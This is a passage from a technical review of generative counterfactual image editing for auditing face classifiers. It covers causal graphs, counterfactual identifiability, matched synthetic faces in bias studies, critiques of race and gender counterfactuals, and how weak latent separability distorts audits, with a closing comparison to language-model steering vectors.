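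The more serious weakness is the assumption that the six attributes are independent, which is clearly false of mustaches and maleness. Alipour and colleagues note that their edits also change other attributes, and consider this a sign that the edited faces are realistic. They describe the shift predictor as approximating the distribution of codes among faces that have the desired attribute. Faces with mustaches are mostly male, so a code from that distribution will usually produce a male face. The necessity score for not having a mustache may therefore partly measure the effect of maleness. They concede that the method "does not effectively disentangle the effects between attributes", and propose learning a causal model to separate direct from indirect effects.

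The sample is also small, and each score uses only the faces in it that have a particular attribute and label. If 100 of 200 faces are eligible, the standard error of a score can be as high as 0.05. If only ten are, which is plausible for bald faces labelled attractive, it can reach 0.16.

### Building the causal graph in

A researcher can specify how attributes influence each other instead of assuming they are independent. *Counterfactual Image Editing* (2024) gives the example of making a face older, where an editor that ignores causal relationships may not turn the hair grey. ImageCFGen, the method Dash and colleagues used to audit the attractiveness classifier in the previous section, takes a causal graph from the user and learns the strength of each arrow from labelled data.

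For age, Dash and colleagues assumed that youth affects grey hair, a receding hairline and eyeglasses. They estimated the probability of each feature among young and old faces in the training data. To make a person older, the method sets "young" to 0 and recalculates the three features from these probabilities before it generates the new face. Changing young faces to old produced a bias of −0.136 in the attractiveness classifier, and changing old faces to young produced 0.087. Unlike the hair colour results, these figures include the effects of the other features that age was assumed to change.

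ImageCFGen takes the causal direction as an input, whereas CAGE infers it, so ImageCFGen's output cannot be used to detect a wrong arrow in the causal graph. Dash and colleagues therefore avoided "male" as an attribute. They cite the CausalGAN graph, in which gender affects smiling and narrow eyes, as an example of an assumption that is hard to defend.

Morpho-MNIST, for which the correct answers are known, provides a test of how well the method follows its causal graph. After changes to thickness, the method's median error was 0.408, compared with 0.253 for DeepSCM, an earlier method that also uses a causal graph. After changes to brightness, the method's median error was 10.7, compared with 12.5 for DeepSCM. A digit classifier with 98.3% accuracy recognized the requested digit in 97.3% of edited images.

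The researchers could test only the realism of the face edits, because nobody knows what the correct edits would look like. They showed 66 respondents pairs of images, each with an edited face and a reconstruction of the unedited one, and asked which was edited. Respondents averaged 5.15 correct answers out of 10, about what guessing would give. This is good evidence that the edits look natural, but a natural-looking face can still differ from how that particular person would look when older.

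### Why photographs may not settle the counterfactual

Dash and colleagues acknowledge that two causal models can agree on all the observed data, and even on the results of experiments, yet produce different counterfactuals. Their guarantee therefore assumes that the true model belongs to a class in which the data determine the equations. A counterfactual is identifiable if every model in the permitted class that fits the data produces the same result. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman show how a counterfactual can fail to be identifiable even when the causal graph is known, nothing unobserved influences both cause and effect, and the data are unlimited.

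Their simplest example has a treatment T that is 0 or 1, a hidden number U spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an outcome Y. In the first model, Y = U when T = 1 and Y = U − 1 when T = 0. In the second, Y = U when T = 1 and Y = −U when T = 0. In both models, Y is spread evenly between 0 and 1 when T = 1 and between −1 and 0 when T = 0, so we cannot distinguish them using any dataset of T and Y.

Suppose someone had T = 0 and Y = −0.3. What would Y have been with T = 1? In the first model, U must have been 0.7, so Y would have been 0.7. In the second, U must have been 0.3, so Y would have been 0.3.

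When Y is a single number, this ambiguity disappears if Y always rises with U (or always falls), whatever the treatment. Each person then has the same rank with and without the treatment, so someone at the 70th percentile without it is also at the 70th percentile with it. This rules out the second model.

An image has many hidden factors, and for these Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman give a general counterexample based on rotation. Applied to a generator that takes age as an input, it works like this:

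1. Let two hidden numbers, u₁ and u₂, follow independent standard bell curves. Plotted on paper, they form a round cloud.
2. In the first generator, u₁ sets the width of the face and u₂ sets how curly the hair is, at every age.
3. The second generator draws young faces in the same way. For old faces, it first rotates the point (u₁, u₂) by 90 degrees, to (−u₂, u₁), so u₁ now sets the curliness and −u₂ sets the width.
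4. Rotating a round cloud does not change it. The second generator therefore produces wide faces, narrow faces, curly hair and straight hair in exactly the same combinations as the first, among both young and old.
5. Take a young person with u₁ = 2 and u₂ = 0, who has a very wide face and average hair in both generators. The first generator ages this person into someone with a wide face and average hair. The second gives them a face of average width and very curly hair.

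Ordinary photographs, each showing one person at one age, cannot show which generator is right. Photographs of the same people at both ages could.

The same reasoning applies to linear separability in a generator that receives only a code. Suppose one generator draws a smile when the first number in its code is positive and a beard when the second is positive. A second generator does the same, but first swaps those two numbers whenever the third is negative. The two numbers are independent and have the same distribution, so both generators produce the same mix of pictures. In the first generator, a hyperplane separates smiling from unsmiling faces perfectly, and adding a smile never adds a beard. In the second, no hyperplane separates them with more than 75% accuracy. There, the difference between the average codes of smiling and unsmiling faces points equally along the first two numbers,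 and a two-unit step in that direction raises the share of bearded faces from 50% to 92%.

CAGE would find no effect of smiling on beards in the first generator and a large one in the second. Each finding would be correct for its generator, but neither would be evidence about people. Training probably favours the simpler arrangement, as Karras and colleagues argued for W, but a generator can match the photographs without it.

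### Measuring and removing the ambiguity

The effectiveness test from the previous section does not detect this problem. *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (Vishnubhatla, Ma and colleagues, 2026) discusses another check, that setting an attribute to the value it already has must return the original picture, but this does not detect the problem either. Both generators in the ageing example pass both checks.

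Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman propose a more direct test. They train one model, then a second that fits the data equally well but disagrees with the first about counterfactuals as much as possible. The largest disagreement the second model can reach without fitting worse shows how far the data fail to determine the counterfactuals. For the brightness of Morpho-MNIST digits, a case with one hidden number and a fixed form of equation, the fit began to worsen as soon as the models disagreed, which indicates that the data determine the counterfactuals. In a synthetic case with two hidden numbers, the disagreement reached about 1 before the fit worsened. On their scale, 1 is the typical squared difference between an observed outcome and its counterfactual, so the possible error was as large as the effect itself.

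Restricting what a model may learn can also remove the ambiguity. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker, 2025) extends the rank-preserving condition from single numbers to images. Its method requires the generator to turn hidden factors into images by optimal transport, the matching of two distributions that moves points the least overall. Under some conditions on the distributions, only one such map exists, so every model in the class gives the same counterfactual. In the ageing example, this excludes the generator that rotates the hidden numbers. The counterfactual could still be wrong, because if real faces aged that way, the rule would exclude the correct model.

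De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues argue that earlier image models without an identification result, including several built around causal graphs, cannot support causal claims. Vishnubhatla and colleagues add that the optimal transport condition must be imposed during training and cannot be added afterward to a generator trained only to produce images. A numerical search finds the code or noise that reproduces a photograph, but it recovers the person's hidden factors only if the generator was trained as part of a causal model.

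This limit applies to current diffusion models as well as StyleGAN. *Causal-Adapter* attaches a causal graph to a frozen text-to-image diffusion model. Its edits were reversible enough to suggest that it behaves consistently in practice, but the paper describes exact identifiability as an open challenge.

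## Matched synthetic faces as controlled experiments

Auditing a classifier requires pictures that differ in known ways, and people can report those differences by looking at the pictures. It does not require knowing how a particular person would have looked with darker skin or longer hair. Balakrishnan and colleagues based their 2020 study of gender classifiers on this idea. They generated 1,000 sets of eight matched faces, varying skin tone, hair length and gender, and had people rate every picture.

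### Why photographs were not enough

The Pilot Parliaments Benchmark contains portraits of members of six national parliaments in Scandinavia and Africa. In 2017, three commercial gender classifiers made far more errors on its dark-skinned women than on its other groups, and people usually conclude that dark skin itself causes the errors. Balakrishnan and colleagues trained two classifiers, one on CelebA and one on FairFace, and saw the same pattern on their copy of the benchmark.

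However, the benchmark has almost no light-skinned women with short hair, and very few long-haired men. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier misclassifies 20% of short-haired women and 4% of long-haired women, whatever their skin tone. If 75% of the dark-skinned women and 10% of the light-skinned women have short hair, the error rate is 16% for dark-skinned women and 5.6% for light-skinned women. Dark skin appears to nearly triple the error rate, although skin tone has no effect. Statistical adjustment can do little to correct this, because there are so few short-haired, light-skinned women to compare with.

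### How the sets were made

Balakrishnan and colleagues fitted boundaries in StyleGAN2's W space to people's ratings of 5,000 generated faces, then orthogonalised the resulting attribute directions. To make a set of matched faces, they drew a new latent code and shifted it to a point on the skin, hair and gender boundaries at once. From there, they generated one face for each combination of low and high values of the three attributes, for a total of eight.

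They call each set of eight a transect. Because every set starts in the middle, all eight faces are edited. Starting from an unedited picture would have left one face in each set without editing artefacts, and a classifier might have responded to the artefacts.

People then rated all 8,000 pictures for seven attributes and for how fake they looked. Including those for the first 5,000 pictures, the 520,000 ratings took about ten hours to collect and cost about $6,200.

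### Why the ratings matter more than the intended edit

In one set, the generator was supposed to produce a woman, but the raters saw a man. A researcher who trusted the intended label would have counted the answer "male" as the classifier's mistake. Such failures can also make a classifier look biased when it isn't. If edits towards "female" fail on 10% of short-haired faces and 2% of long-haired ones, a classifier that agrees perfectly with people will seem to make more errors on short-haired faces. Balakrishnan and colleagues therefore used the raters' answers as the correct gender labels. The ratings also showed how much each attribute had changed and which other attributes had changed with it.

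They also used the ratings to remove faces that looked likely to be fake, and faces in the ambiguous middle of the scale for gender, skin tone or hair length, which left 5,713. They then removed children and teenagers, who do not appear in the parliamentary benchmark, which left 5,335.

This pruning weakens the matching. If each picture had survived independently with the same probability, only about 4% of the sets would still have all eight faces. The true share is probably higher, because flaws in a starting face tend to carry over to the rest of its set. Even so, the later analysis pools the pictures and does not compare faces within a set. The pruning also removes the faces whose gender people found hardest to judge, so the results apply to faces that look clearly male or female.

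### What the classifiers responded to

Both classifiers made more errors on women than on men, and more on short-haired women than on long-haired women. Hair length made little difference for men. When Balakrishnan and colleagues compared faces of the same gender and hair length, skin tone had no consistent effect.

They then fitted a logistic regression to estimate the effect of each attribute with the others held fixed:

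ln(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + Σⱼ βⱼxⱼ,

where p is the probability that the classifier errs on a picture and each xⱼ is 1 if the picture has a certain property, such as dark skin, and 0 if not. A coefficient βⱼ of 0.69 means that the property doubles the odds of an error. There were 17 such variables, covering gender, skin tone, hair length, facial hair, makeup, expression and age.

Facial hair, gender, makeup, hair length and age all had significant effects, while skin colour had a negligible one. The experiment's results therefore match the benchmark's on gender but not on skin tone. The benchmark results suggest adding photographs of dark-skinned women to the training data, while the experimental results suggest adding long-haired men and short-haired women of all races, along with more children, teenagers and possibly older people.

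The result is good evidence about these two classifiers but weaker evidence about the commercial ones, which Balakrishnan and colleagues did not test, partly because outsiders cannot reproduce them. Classifiers with similar error patterns on a benchmark may still fail for different reasons.

The classifiers' cut-off between "male" and "female" may also explain part of the gender effect. At the standard cut-off of 0.5, most errors were on women, but a cut-off of 0.8 gave the fewest errors overall. This suggests that both classifiers' scores were skewed towards "male" on generated faces.

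### Three conditions for the adjustment

Regression can correct for attributes that changed by accident, but only under three conditions, which Balakrishnan and colleagues set out themselves.

The model must fit the data, but this one adds up separate effects, so it cannot represent the hair-length effect that appeared for women but not for men in the group comparisons. Its single hair-length coefficient blends the results for women and men. Age and gender also interacted, and one classifier often mistook young boys for girls, which was another reason to leave children out.

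The regression model must include every relevant attribute. Making men's hair longer often also gave them beards, probably because long-haired men in the training photographs tend to have facial hair. A beard makes a man easier to recognise as male, and Balakrishnan and colleagues think this is probably why longer hair did not raise the errors on men. Since people had rated facial hair, the regression could adjust for it.

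The regression could not adjust for earrings. The edits that turned dark-skinned men into dark-skinned women tended to add them, which Balakrishnan and colleagues noticed only after collecting the ratings. An unmeasured attribute that changes along with the edited one and affects the outcome is a hidden confounder. Here it casts doubt in particular on the finding that skin tone had no consistent effect on women's error rates. If dark skin raised the error rate on women by three percentage points and earrings lowered it by three, the experiment would find no effect of skin tone. Skin tone had no consistent effect on men either, which is some evidence that dark skin does not raise error rates in general, but the benchmark's largest errors were on women. Rating the images for earrings and repeating the regression would show whether earrings hid an effect of skin tone.

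Finally, the regression must leave out anything that the attribute of interest influences. This rule can be hard to apply. For example, faces that looked female wore more makeup even in the matched sets, and it is hard to tell whether the rule excludes it. If makeup is an accidental by-product of the edit, it belongs in the regression. If it is part of how gender affects a face, it is a mediator, and including it leaves only the direct effect of gender.

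### Recognising the same person

Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, extended the method to programs that decide whether two pictures show the same person. They used EG3D, a GAN that controls head pose directly. To find directions for race and gender, they fitted SVMs to 100,000 latent codes labelled by a public classifier. People checked the edits but did not define the boundaries.

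One study made six versions of each of 100 starting faces, one male and one female for each of three races (White, Black and East Asian). The researchers varied the pose, lighting, expression and age of each version, which gave 10,200 pictures. They then formed 12,000 pairs meant to show the same person and 36,000 meant to show two different people of the same race and gender.

Generated faces have no true identity, so nine people judged each pair. The researchers dropped the two highest and two lowest scores and averaged the other five. Including ratings of single pictures, they collected 555,000 annotations.

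All three recognition models that Liang and colleagues tested had lower error rates on White faces than on Black and East Asian faces. One model did much worse on Black women when the pose changed, and all three did worst on Black men when the age changed. Balakrishnan and colleagues had earlier found that skin tone had a negligible effect, but the two results do not conflict. The studies tested different tasks, and Balakrishnan and colleagues varied skin tone, while Liang and colleagues changed the whole appearance that a classifier associates with a race.

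Another possible explanation is that the generator draws Black and East Asian faces with less variety, so that images meant to show two different people really do look alike and are hard for a program to tell apart. Liang and colleagues reduced this risk by selecting starting faces with varied geometry, and found no statistical difference between groups in how people judged the pairs. But people tend to be better at telling apart faces from their own group, and the researchers could not control where their raters came from. If most raters had trouble with the same groups as the programs did, the problem would not show up in the ratings.

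*GANDiff-FR* (Reaj, Fahad and colleagues, 2025) uses StyleGAN3 to generate the people but replaces latent edits with a diffusion model that changes pose, lighting or expression directly in the picture. Its 10,000 faces cover five groups, with 200 people in each and ten pictures of each person. The paper attributes 42% of the remaining bias to lighting, 31% to pose and 27% to expression. It does not explain how it estimated these shares, which add up to 100% and so leave nothing for interactions or other causes.

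Reaj and colleagues' other figures are also hard to rely on. They report a gap between the best and worst group of 6.3 percentage points for the recognition method ArcFace and 2.5 for AdaFace, but their own results by group give 4.4 and 1.3. AdaFace has the smaller gap either way, so the ranking is probably sound. Their claim about lighting is more doubtful, since Liang and colleagues found the models fairly consistent across groups when the lighting changed. That finding deserves more weight here because people checked the identity in every pair.

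### Testing models and people that judge faces

Researchers have also used matched faces to study social judgements, which have no right answer. *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model* (Hausladen, Knott and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely CLIP associated each of Liang and colleagues' faces with words for traits such as friendliness. Race, gender and age all affected the associations, and the results for Black women were the most extreme. But smiling changed the associations more than age did, and lighting changed them about as much as age.

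Hausladen and colleagues also found small differences in brightness between the race and gender versions of the same starting face, which earlier checks had not covered. Since CLIP responds to lighting, some of the apparent effect of race could be an effect of brightness. They leave testing this to future work.

*Smiles in Profiles* (Athey, Karlan and colleagues, 2022) studies how people respond to faces, specifically whether a smile helps borrowers on Kiva, a charitable lending site. Kiva's records were not enough to answer this, because 77% of the women smiled in their pictures but only 33% of the men did, and the men and women differed in many other ways.

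For a first experiment with 410 participants, Athey and colleagues used 20 base images to make eight versions each, varying smile, gender and whether the picture showed much of the body. They made the smile and gender edits along latent directions, and added the body shots with ordinary image editing. Each participant chose between two loan profiles six times. The two profiles always came from different base images, so nobody saw the same face with and without a smile side by side. The researchers estimated the effect with a choice model that gives each base image its own level of appeal:

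P(choose j over k) = exp(uⱼ)/(exp(uⱼ) + exp(uₖ)),

where u is the sum of the image's appeal and the effects of its features. The estimate for smiling was 0.298. For two profiles that differ only in the smile, this gives exp(0.298)/(exp(0.298) + 1), or about 57% for the smiling one. The estimate for a male face was −0.385, which gives about 40%. In a second experiment with 436 participants and a real $10 loan at stake, glasses and sunglasses lowered the chance of being chosen, while age made no clear difference.

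The effects had the same sign as those in Kiva's records but were larger. The experiment is better evidence than the records that smiling matters, though it used only 20 base images and its participants were probably not Kiva lenders. Athey and colleagues tuned the strength of each edit by hand and blended the result back into the original picture, which probably made the pictures cleaner. But they did not have people rate every attribute afterwards, so any unintended change to another attribute would count as part of the smile's effect.

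Newer studies can skip the latent space. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a Gemini image model to edit 48 real photographs of people in six occupations. The model redrew each face in ten combinations of race and gender while keeping the clothes, background and pose the same. The intended race and gender were both visible in 97.9% of the resulting 480 pictures.

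When five vision-language models compared two versions of the same photograph, they tended to pick the man as the higher earner and the woman as the safer person to approach. A single "gender bias" score would therefore hide these opposite effects. Chen and colleagues discarded 19.2% of the comparisons, mostly because a model refused to answer. The share of usable answers varied by race, especially on the safety question, so those results describe only the comparisons that the models answered.

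### Can race or gender be changed alone?

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues against the idea behind such experiments, that racial discrimination is the effect of switching the race of otherwise identical people. In her view, "discrimination" both describes an action and condemns it, so deciding whether it took place requires an account of what the racial categories consist of and a moral theory of fair treatment. A measured difference can't supply either.

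Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, apply the argument to causal diagrams, which assume modularity: a researcher can change one causal link without changing the others. They discuss a well-known study of graduate admissions at Berkeley, where 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants got in. Women applied more often to the competitive departments, and the gap vanished when applicants were compared within departments. The standard diagram has one arrow from sex to admission and another from sex to choice of department. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status. If so, holding them fixed while changing sex changes what is being studied instead of isolating sex.

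The gender coefficient of Balakrishnan and colleagues describes a change of gender with makeup, facial hair and hair length held constant. Someone who thinks those features are part of what people mean by a feminine or masculine appearance will doubt that what remains should be called "gender".

The usual reply is that these experiments concern perceived features, which are all that Balakrishnan and colleagues' labels describe. Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019) cite this criticism in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, the later version of their audit of a smiling classifier. They reply that the characteristics they edit, such as a beard, may be associated with a social group but neither constitute it nor result from it. Some researchers who study human decisions similarly define the treatment as the decision-maker's perception of a person's race,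 rather than the race itself.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, argue that perceiving someone's race changes how an observer perceives everything else. They imagine a society that believes in witches. An onlooker who sees a woman in a pointed hat wave a stick sees a witch casting a spell. Without the hat, the same movements look like a woman talking to herself. In this example, the hat changes the action the onlooker perceives as well as the woman's perceived status. They cite experiments in which people were more likely to see a push as violent when the person pushing was Black, and more likely to classify a face as white when the person wore high-status clothes.

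*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) notes that causal models of racial discrimination have both critics and defenders, and the dispute remains open. It concludes that researchers can still test for discrimination, but must say what they count as part of perceiving race and what they count as a separate influence.

The objection is weaker against a narrow claim about a program, such as that a classifier makes more errors when a generator darkens the skin in a picture. That claim is clear regardless of what race is. The objection is stronger when the picture is judged by a person or by a model trained on what people write. In the lending experiment, changing a face from female to male probably changed what participants assumed about the borrower's needs and character, and the estimate includes the effects of those assumptions.

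Finding which attribute causes a classifier's errors may not settle whether the classifier is racially biased. Suppose hair length, not skin tone, explains the errors on the parliamentary benchmark. An engineer then knows which photographs to add. But if short hair is more common among dark-skinned women, the classifier will still misclassify them more often than light-skinned women. Balakrishnan and colleagues accept that photographs give useful information about such unequal results within a particular population. Whether to call the inequality racial bias depends on whether hair counts as a confounder or as part of how the group looks, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers to defend that choice openly.

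## When weak separability undermines a causal conclusion

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a classifier f responds to attribute A, such as smiling, but f responds only to attribute B, such as makeup. Let n and m be the true unit normal vectors for A and B, and let β be f's slope on B, the increase in its output when a latent code moves one unit along m. The researcher doesn't know n, so they edit codes along a unit direction d that estimates it.

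A step of length α along d moves the code α(d·n) units towards A and α(d·m) units towards B. The output of f changes by βα(d·m), and B causes all of that change. Dividing by the distance moved towards A gives the apparent effect of one unit of A:

false effect = β(d·m)/(d·n).

With β = 1, d·n = 0.5 and d·m = 0.3, the apparent effect is 0.6, although the true effect is zero. The step length α cancels, so a shorter edit gives the same error. A direction with d·n = 0.95 and the same overlap with B would give an apparent effect of about 0.32. Much of the error from weak separability therefore comes from a small denominator, d·n, because the direction fitted to a barely encoded attribute may be poorly aligned with it.

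The error has two sources. If d deviates from n by an angle θ, towards some unit vector u perpendicular to n, then

(d·m)/(d·n) = n·m + (tan θ)(u·m).

The first term is the entanglement between the two attributes, which remains even when the researcher knows n exactly. The second term comes from a poor estimate of n.

### How good a direction a weak attribute gives

The size of θ depends on the number of labelled codes and how much of the attribute they explain. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) analyses the error of least squares when the number of examples is comparable to the number of dimensions. If the inputs are independent with equal variance, and the number of examples N is larger than the number of dimensions p, the expected squared error of the fitted weights is about σ²p/(N − p), where σ² is the variance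 the inputs don't explain.

Now scale the attribute's score to variance 1, and let R² be the share of that variance that a linear function of the code explains. The true weight vector has squared length R², and the error vector has squared length of about (1 − R²)p/(N − p). In 512 dimensions the error is nearly perpendicular to the true vector, so

cosine between d and n ≈ 1/√(1 + [(1 − R²)/R²]·p/(N − p)).

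The table applies this to codes of 512 numbers. By Sheppard's formula, the boundaries for the two attributes would be about 75% and 60% accurate.

| Labelled codes | Cosine if the code explains half the variance | Cosine if it explains a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| 5,000 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 20,000 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 100,000 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

These figures assume graded scores, codes from Z, a linear relationship, and an unexplained part that behaves like random noise. In a real generator, the unexplained part combines curvature and labelling errors. A ridge penalty, which shrinks the weights, would help mainly when there are few codes. With 1,000 codes, the best possible penalty would raise the stronger attribute's cosine from 0.70 to about 0.76 and the weaker one's from 0.31 to about 0.41. With 5,000 codes, it would raise the weaker attribute's cosine only from 0.70 to about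 0.71. In W, where the numbers in a code are correlated, the cosine could be much lower because plain least squares makes its largest errors along directions in which codes barely vary.

Yes-or-no labels also carry less information than graded scores. *Finite sample rates for logistic regression with small noise or few samples* (2023) studies codes whose entries are independent Gaussians, where the label is "yes" if a projection of the code plus noise is positive. The table's two columns correspond to noise with a standard deviation one and three times that of the projection. With these labels, least squares on 5,000 codes would give cosines of about 0.90 and 0.61.

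Random error of this size changes any one attribute less than one might expect from the cosines. In 512 dimensions, a random u typically has an overlap of about 0.044 with a given m. At a cosine of 0.70, tan θ is about 1, so the typical false effect from one other attribute is 0.045β, and it is equally likely to be positive or negative. If f responded equally to 20 unrelated attributes, the combined error would be about 0.2β. An overlap as large as 0.3 with one particular attribute probably has a systematic cause.

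Biased labels are one such cause. Suppose the labelling network's smile score rises by r for each unit along the smile direction n, and by q for each unit along the perpendicular makeup direction m. Even with unlimited data, the fitted direction is then proportional to rn + qm, and the false effect is βq/r. The same labelling bias therefore produces a larger false effect when the attribute is weakly encoded. With q = 0.2, the false effect is 0.25β when r = 0.8 and 0.67β when r = 0.3. Balakrishnan and colleagues avoided classifier labels because of this kind of bias, although human raters can share some of it.

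### Longer edits

Weak attributes also need longer edits. Raising an attribute's score by one standard deviation takes a step of 1/(√(R²)·cos θ). With 5,000 graded labels, that is 1.5 units for the stronger attribute in the table and 4.5 for the weaker one. A change of two standard deviations would take 3 and 9 units respectively, and Shen and colleagues saw faces lose their identity beyond about 5 units. More labels would only partly help, because even a perfect direction for the weaker attribute would need 3.2 units per standard deviation.

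*Assessing Sample Quality via the Latent Space of Generative Models* (2024) scores each latent code by how densely the generator's usual codes fill the region around it. In a StyleGAN2 example, as codes moved along a pose direction in W, images with low scores contained artefacts, while those with high scores looked better. Computing the score requires only the code, so a researcher can discard edits that go too far before generating any images.

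Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that common methods of changing a network's internal values, including shifts along the difference between two averages, often push the network into states that it doesn't normally reach. They call this departure harmless if the later layers ignore it, and "pernicious" if it activates pathways that the network doesn't normally use, because these can produce exactly the output that the researcher expected.

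In an image audit, f might therefore output "male" because of an artefact in a badly distorted face, not because of the added beard as the researcher expected. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), which builds on the work of Grant and colleagues, notes that in a real network nobody knows which interventions succeed for the right reason. This is less of a problem in an image audit because people can look at the edited picture, but small artefacts may affect f without being visible.

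### Directions learned from extreme examples

Fitting a boundary to the clearest examples gives a more precise direction if the attribute's score is linear in the latent code. If it isn't, the direction may describe how the extremes differ but fit the faces in between badly.

Suppose that, in some W space, hair colour is unrelated to age for 96% of faces, but nearly all of the oldest 2% have grey hair and none of the youngest 2% do. If the averages of these two extreme groups differ by 4.8 units along the age direction and 2.4 units along the grey-hair direction, the difference between them includes 0.5 units of greying per unit of ageing. Splitting all the faces at the median age instead gives only about 0.06.

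An auditor who uses the first direction on a face of about 40 would add grey hair that usually doesn't accompany ageing in that part of the space. If f responds to grey hair, the auditor would find a false effect of 0.5β. Accuracy on the unfiltered faces would be a better guide to this error than accuracy on the extreme faces, which would not reveal it.

### When no effect means no change

Weak separability can also hide a real effect. If f responds only to A, with slope γ, an edit of length α changes its output by γα(d·n). With d·n = 0.31, the value in the table for 1,000 codes and a weak attribute, the researcher sees less than a third of the effect that a perfect direction would give, and may see none if f has a threshold. The edit can also change A and still have no overall effect, if γ(d·n) and β(d·m) cancel out. The earrings in Balakrishnan and colleagues' pictures might have hidden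 an effect of skin tone in this way.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a study of a language model, shows how hard a null result can be to interpret. A linear classifier could read one fact perfectly from the model's activations. Adding multiples of the classifier's direction to the activations, the language-model counterpart of a latent edit, had no consistent effect on the answers for additions of up to 8.6% of the activations' usual norm. The model may not use the direction, or the additions may have been too small.

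The researchers also tried a version that used the correct answers to choose the sign of each edit, in case positive and negative effects were cancelling out. The results were identical, but mostly because the two versions differed only on trials where the rate of truthful answers stayed at zero whatever the researchers did. An image audit has the same problem if f gives nearly every starting face a probability of 0.99, since an edit can then barely raise f's output.

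### Accurate boundaries that still mislead

Even a highly accurate classifier can give a poor direction, for example when two attributes are entangled. For the two perfectly separable attributes whose normal vectors met at 60 degrees, the false effect is 0.5β even if the researcher knows n exactly, which is about ten times the typical error from random noise at a cosine of 0.70.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a classifier that maximises the margin, such as an SVM, can give weight to other features even when one set of features identifies a concept perfectly and is separate from the rest. This happens when the other features also separate the examples closest to the boundary, because using them widens the margin.

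Take a toy code whose first number controls smiling and whose second controls makeup. There are four faces:

- smiling: (1, 1) and (3, −1)
- not smiling: (−1, −1) and (−3, 1)

The first number alone separates the groups perfectly, with a margin of 1, but the SVM returns the direction (0.71, 0.71) because its margin is larger, at 1.41. Both directions have 100% accuracy, but a step along the SVM's direction adds as much makeup as smile, so the false effect is the full β. This problem can't be seen in the overall averages, since smiling and unsmiling faces have the same average makeup. The difference between the group averages is (4, 0), which is the correct direction.

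Orthogonalisation can make this worse. Suppose that the smile direction is correct, (1, 0), but the fitted makeup boundary has normal vector (0.71, 0.71) because that SVM also used smiling as a cue. Projecting the makeup normal out of the smile direction gives (0.5, −0.5). Moving along this new direction removes a unit of makeup for each unit of smiling it adds, although the researcher meant to hold makeup fixed. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments on text, a similar procedure removed more of the useful features as the correlation between the concept and the main task grew.

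Their theorem concerns separable data and a hard margin, so it applies most directly to boundaries fitted to clear examples. When many codes overlap, an SVM depends on more than a few points near the boundary, so the effect should be weaker. The effect is still a reason to compare the SVM's direction with the difference of means.

### Evidence from language models and image editors

The best evidence that separability predicts successful edits comes from language models. Researchers "steer" these models by adding a vector to their internal values, often the difference between the average values for examples with and without some behaviour. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) tested whether separability predicts successful steering, using six models and 38 multiple-choice datasets covering personality, truthfulness and safety. Half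 of each dataset was used to build the vector and the other half to measure steerability, the rate at which the model's preference for the target answer rose with the vector's strength.

Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖μ‖²/(Tr Σ⁺ + Tr Σ⁻),

where μ is the difference between the two averages, and Tr Σ⁺ and Tr Σ⁻ are the total variances within the two groups. Its correlation with steerability was 0.76 overall and ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 across the six models. It was still 0.74 after they controlled for either the dataset or the layer of the network.

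Bhattarai and Alhanai then made artificial data with a known true direction. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the estimated and true directions, so they suggest that steering works when the estimate is close to the true direction. Some of this correlation is expected mathematically, because the squared sampling error in a difference of averages is the total variance divided by the number of examples in each group, so the ratio largely determines how accurate the estimate is. The artificial data also seem to have no other feature that differed systematically between the groups, so this part of the study doesn't cover biased labels or entanglement.

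The paper stresses that its results are correlations, and that a third factor could cause both separability and steerability. Steerability is also a limited guide for causal audits because it measures how far the target moves, which corresponds to d·n, while the false effect also depends on d·m. A behaviour could be easy to steer even if steering it also changes other behaviours.

An earlier study, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), found the same pattern for 36 behaviours in one model. Behaviours whose examples were better separated along the steering direction had larger effects and fewer examples that moved the wrong way. Across all behaviours, about a third of the examples moved the wrong way, and the share for individual behaviours ranged from 3% to 50%, so steering can work on average and still fail on many examples.

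Braun also tried directions from two trained classifiers. For a behaviour that steered badly, linear discriminant analysis, which accounts for the spread within each group, still separated the examples completely, and logistic regression left only minimal overlap. However, both were tested on the same 1,000 examples used to fit them, and the model's internal vectors have 4,096 dimensions, enough for a hyperplane to fit any labels on that many examples. The difference of means is less flexible and was more informative, because its groups overlapped for the behaviours that were hard to steer.

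Separability may predict which concepts can be edited but not which examples will respond to the edit. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) studied a medical language model and found a correlation of −0.002 between a classifier's confidence about a case and the effect of steering on that case.

No published study appears to have run the equivalent test on an image generator, measuring for many attributes how separability relates to leakage or to audit errors. The closest evidence is indirect and comes from *CASL*, where smiling, "young" and "big nose" rank in the same order by SVM accuracy and by edit precision, but these are only three attributes in one model. The difference between language models and image generators also matters here, because an image generator normally receives codes from a known distribution, and an auditor can look at the whole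 output of an edit.

Bender and colleagues show that an edit's success in latent space can be a poor guide to its success in the image. They edited images in an image encoder's representation space and used a separate network to turn each edited representation back into a picture. They first counted "latent flips", where an edit crossed the boundary of a linear copy of the classifier, and then checked the generated pictures with the real classifier and by re-encoding them.

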